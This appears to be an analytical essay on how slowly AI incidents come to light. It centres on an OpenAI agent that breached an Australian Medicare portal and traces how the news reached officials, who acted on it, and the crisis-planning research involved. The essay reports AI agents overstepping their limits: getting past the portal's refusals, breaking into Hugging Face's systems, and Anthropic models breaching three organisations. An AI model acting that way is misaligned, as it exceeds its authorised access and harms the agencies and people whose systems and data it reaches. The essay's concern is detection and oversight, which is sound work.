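The warning didn't protect the Medicare website. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the site as a legacy system. Basic security measures might not have kept the agent out, and three weeks was too short to replace the system.

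### Harm that nobody has detected

The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent viewed non-public statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

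Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of the break-in on 11 September, when it read an email from OpenAI. Its *detection lag*, the time between an event and the responsible organisation learning of it, was 12 weeks. During those weeks, the agency's records would presumably have shown no break-ins by AI agents.

An empty incident log is stronger evidence that nothing happened when the organisation would have noticed most incidents. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody broke into its systems last quarter. If it would have noticed 90% of break-ins by now, seeing no alarm lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would have noticed 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

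A long detection lag also makes recent periods look safer than they were. If the hospital took 84 days to learn of every break-in, a July-to-September report written on 30 September would include only break-ins from the first eight days of July. The latest quarter would nearly always look better than the one before. Public records have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, dates the Medicare incident to 18 June, but the Australian government announced it on 24 September, local time (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). A chart of June incidents drawn in July would have missed it.

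Organisations can shorten the lag by looking at failed attempts as well as successful ones. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the Medicare website had refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. According to Information Age's timeline, based on documents the government tabled in parliament in November, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had described the agent's dealings with the institute as entirely normal. A warning from the institute would probably have come too late to stop the second attempt, but it could have prompted Services Australia to search its records in June.

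### Staff who know before the people who decide

OpenAI's email reached a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 am on 10 September. The tabled documents show how the news then spread.

| Date in September | Who learned of the incident | Time since the email |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The agency's cybersecurity team | 35½ hours |
| 14 | Other technology executives at the agency | 4 days |
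| 15 | The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 5 days |
| 17 | The responsible minister's senior advisers | 7 days |
| 19 | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 9 days |

These documents also correct an earlier account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cited a Guardian report that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. According to Information Age, the two had held several discussions by 19 September.

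For most of those nine days, a minister who said that no AI agent had broken into a government system would have been sincere but wrong. Part of the delay was reasonable, because staff first had to confirm that the email was genuine and the flaw was real. They also took the website offline on the evening of 15 September without waiting for the minister to decide, so the slow spread of the news did little to prolong the danger to that system.

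Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, which was fair given what the agent had seen. But the incident mattered more to other agencies, because it showed that an AI agent with an ordinary research task could break into a government website. Every agency with an old website had reason to check it. The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on the ninth day, when one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had contacted the institute.

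If staff escalate incidents based only on the amount of harm, they will hold back incidents like this one. The escalation rule should also cover any incident involving an ability or behaviour that the organisation did not expect so soon when it made its plans. Whoever owns the relevant trigger should hear about such an incident the same day, even if nobody was hurt.

People who know about an incident may also have reasons to keep it quiet. On 18 September the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An agency can reasonably want time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but such an agreement can delay a warning to others with the same flaw, unless the agency warns them privately.

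Formal records can stay empty even after an incident is public. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then the prime minister had discussed the break-in at a press conference.

### Detection lags among developers

Developers can see far more of what their models do than deployers can, but they also miss incidents or find them late. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune. Anadolu Agency (2026) covered Anthropic's incidents in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

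| Incident | Event | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare website | 18 June | By 12 August | Agency emailed on 10 September; public told on 24 September | Agent viewed non-public statistics and file names |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | Agents broke into the company's live systems |
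| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public told on 30 July | Agents breached three organisations; one model's malicious software ran on 15 systems |

Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began. It found the earlier Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review billions of past test and training runs. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the Medicare break-in.

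The number of incidents a developer has disclosed depends partly on how hard it has looked, so a company that has disclosed three isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that has disclosed none. The pauses that followed incidents in 2026 also depended partly on how hard companies had looked, because a company can't pause in response to something it hasn't detected. OpenAI's first such pause came about a month after the Medicare break-in.

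Any organisation could turn OpenAI's review into a standing trigger. Whenever a comparable organisation reported an incident, a named person would have two weeks to search their own organisation's records for anything similar. This works only if the organisation keeps its records long enough. If Services Australia had deleted its logs after 60 days, then by the time the email arrived it would have had none from 19 June.

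Anthropic announced its three incidents at least three months after the first one. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported a fourth in September, which either happened later or was missed in the first count.

OpenAI was also slow to report the Medicare break-in. It took 55 days to find it and another 29 to notify the agency. According to ITPro, the company said it had spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". It had wanted to give agencies a complete account, but later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

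Bot Mutiny reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and that, according to Marles, Altman didn't mention the incident. Altman may have chosen not to raise it, or his staff may not have told him.

### Which evidence each policy should wait for

If an organisation can't treat an empty log as a reason to wait, it needs another rule for when to act. Sarma and colleagues propose a different rule for each type of policy.

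| Policy | When to act | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability | Access to models before release, and staff who can test them |
| Research and innovation | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Steady funding, since research programmes and training take years |
| Jobs and education | When effects on employment, wages or productivity appear | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining places, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

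In security, this rule works well for a capability that nobody has used yet. A hospital that follows it can improve its defences before a criminal attacks it or anyone else. The Australian advisory in May followed the same logic by asking agencies to respond to what models could do.

But a demonstration helps only if somebody sees it. The agent that broke into the Medicare website was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. No deployer could have tested it, and a government could have tested it only with the kind of early access that Sarma and colleagues recommend.

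Capability tests also don't establish how a model will behave. They could have shown that the agent was able to break into a poorly protected website, but not necessarily that it would do so when somebody asked about medical spending. Incidents provide evidence about behaviour that tests can miss, which is one reason to report them even when they cause little harm.

The rule works only after the evidence has reached the person who must act on it, so it can't help with harm that nobody has detected or reported. A government with an excellent policy for responding to demonstrated capabilities could still leave OpenAI's email unread until the next day.

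Effects on jobs can be just as hard to see from inside an organisation. If an accountancy firm that usually hires 20 juniors a year hires only 10 and dismisses no one, its personnel records will contain no redundancies. The firm may notice the effect only years later, when it has too few experienced accountants to promote. It should count the vacancies it didn't advertise as well as the people who left.

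Waiting for observed effects also works only if the change takes years. Sarma and colleagues accept that AI could automate many office jobs so quickly that retraining would fail, because workers might have no comparable jobs to move into. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a model that finds software flaws may both create a security risk and change what software companies need from their staff.

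### Planning the response before the signal

Another approach is to prepare the response without waiting for any particular signal. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from defence and homeland security. Planners collect many different scenarios, work out what a government would need to be able to do in each, and build the abilities that would be useful in many of them. The paper calls these abilities "capabilities", and the term *response capabilities* distinguishes them from the capabilities of AI models.

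Pandemic planning shows why a government might want this breadth. Influenza was at the top of Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but plans built around it didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that even the most likely scenario will probably not arrive as predicted, so preparations tailored to it are risky to rely on.

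Mengesha and colleagues find similar weaknesses in how the British government treats AI. Its security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. The government's risk register also classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. That label fits a gradual loss of entry-level jobs but not an attack that disables hospitals over a weekend. As a result, they say, the only current route for preparing Britain for an AI emergency is the National Capabilities Assessment, a review of how well the government can respond to crises of any kind. The review covers 23 response capabilities, but the government has named no body to work out which ones an AI crisis would require.

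The scenario library covers four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, the team chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario for every combination of answers. In the cyber class, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. The Medicare incident would be classed as unintended harm from an AI that few people could access and that acted without human approval, though it was far less severe than the national crises in the library.

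Three questions give eight combinations, so four classes could produce 32 scenarios. The paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another. If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe, so the library is deliberately weighted towards extreme events.

Each response capability pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that customers are using. For each scenario, the raters ask five questions about it:

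- Would the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it change the outcome?
- How much harm would it do to other people?

A government then chooses a rule for setting priorities. Under the no-regret rule, a response capability scores a point in each scenario where it would be at least partly effective without severe side effects. A more cautious government might count only the scenarios where nothing else could replace the capability.

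### What the pilot found

In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of its 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. It judged that a government would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. By the paper's measure, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if any one of 12 capabilities was missing.

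Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the five rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore be able to start preparing before its members agree on how likely each crisis is. But the agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because some similarity was almost inevitable. All five rules use the same ratings, and four of them count a response capability even if it is only partly effective. The fifth counts only actions that can change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use counted in 32%, the highest share.

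The ratings are also mostly educated guesses, because governments have never done many of these things. Giving every scenario the same weight avoids forecasting which are more likely, but the result then depends on which scenarios are included. Doubling the number of cyberattack scenarios, for example, would raise the rank of whatever helps against cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also acknowledge that the method assumes a generally competent government and doesn't measure what any real one can do.

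The method still requires monitoring. It can show what a government should have ready, but not when to invest in something too expensive to build immediately. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers and recommend revisiting the library at signposts agreed in advance, which somebody has to watch for.

The least expensive recommendations are probably the most useful. A government could name a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and check that it knows whom to call at AI companies, software suppliers and allied regulators. In Australia, such a list might have brought the AI Safety Institute into the discussion on the day staff confirmed the flaw, four days before it heard.

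### The cost of planning, watching and sharing

A national government could afford to assess the full library. Pairing 65 response capabilities with 28 scenarios gives 1,820 pairs to rate. If two raters each spent ten minutes on every pair, they would need about 600 hours in total, or roughly 15 working weeks. The main expense would be building and maintaining the recommended capabilities, and the pilot doesn't include an estimate of that cost.

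Watching outside evidence takes relatively little time. One person who spent half a day a week on evaluations, official warnings and other organisations' incidents would use about 200 hours a year. Deciding what to ignore is harder. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, or about 12 a day. That was 80% more than the year before, but the increase could reflect better detection as well as more attacks. An organisation should filter such warnings by its own risk scenarios and the software it uses.

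Sharing incident reports is the best remedy for harm that each organisation is likely to miss on its own. Suppose the same attacker breaks into ten agencies, each with a 20% chance of noticing. If their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one notices and can warn the rest. If they all rely on the same monitoring software, they may all miss the attack, and sharing would then help much less.

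Experts seem to consider information and incident sharing worth the cost. Gekker and colleagues had more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other specialists help rank priorities for AI security, and such sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Four of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from some of its recommendations, but incident sharing isn't among those they list as commercially relevant.

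Companies in Australia still largely decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. Requiring every company to report would remove one reason for silence, since a company that reports voluntarily may look less safe than a rival that doesn't.

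On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. Companies don't yet have to report when their models misbehave. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that they will have to do so immediately, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting requirements and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and companies that report promptly may receive some protection from penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government didn't publish the review's findings. There may be good security reasons for this, but it limits what other governments can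 learn.

A report is also useful only if the recipient can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues criticize the reporting laws in California and New York for assuming that an authority can trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports. The Australian home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Services Australia took more than three times that long to open OpenAI's email, and the website stayed online for five and a half days after the email arrived. A monitored address for urgent reports, with someone on duty who can disconnect a system, would cost little compared with most of the measures in the review.

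A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within three days of finding the break-in, the agency would have received the email about 58 days after it happened instead of 84. The first 55 days passed before OpenAI found the break-in, so lawmakers who set a reporting deadline should also specify how often developers must search their own records.
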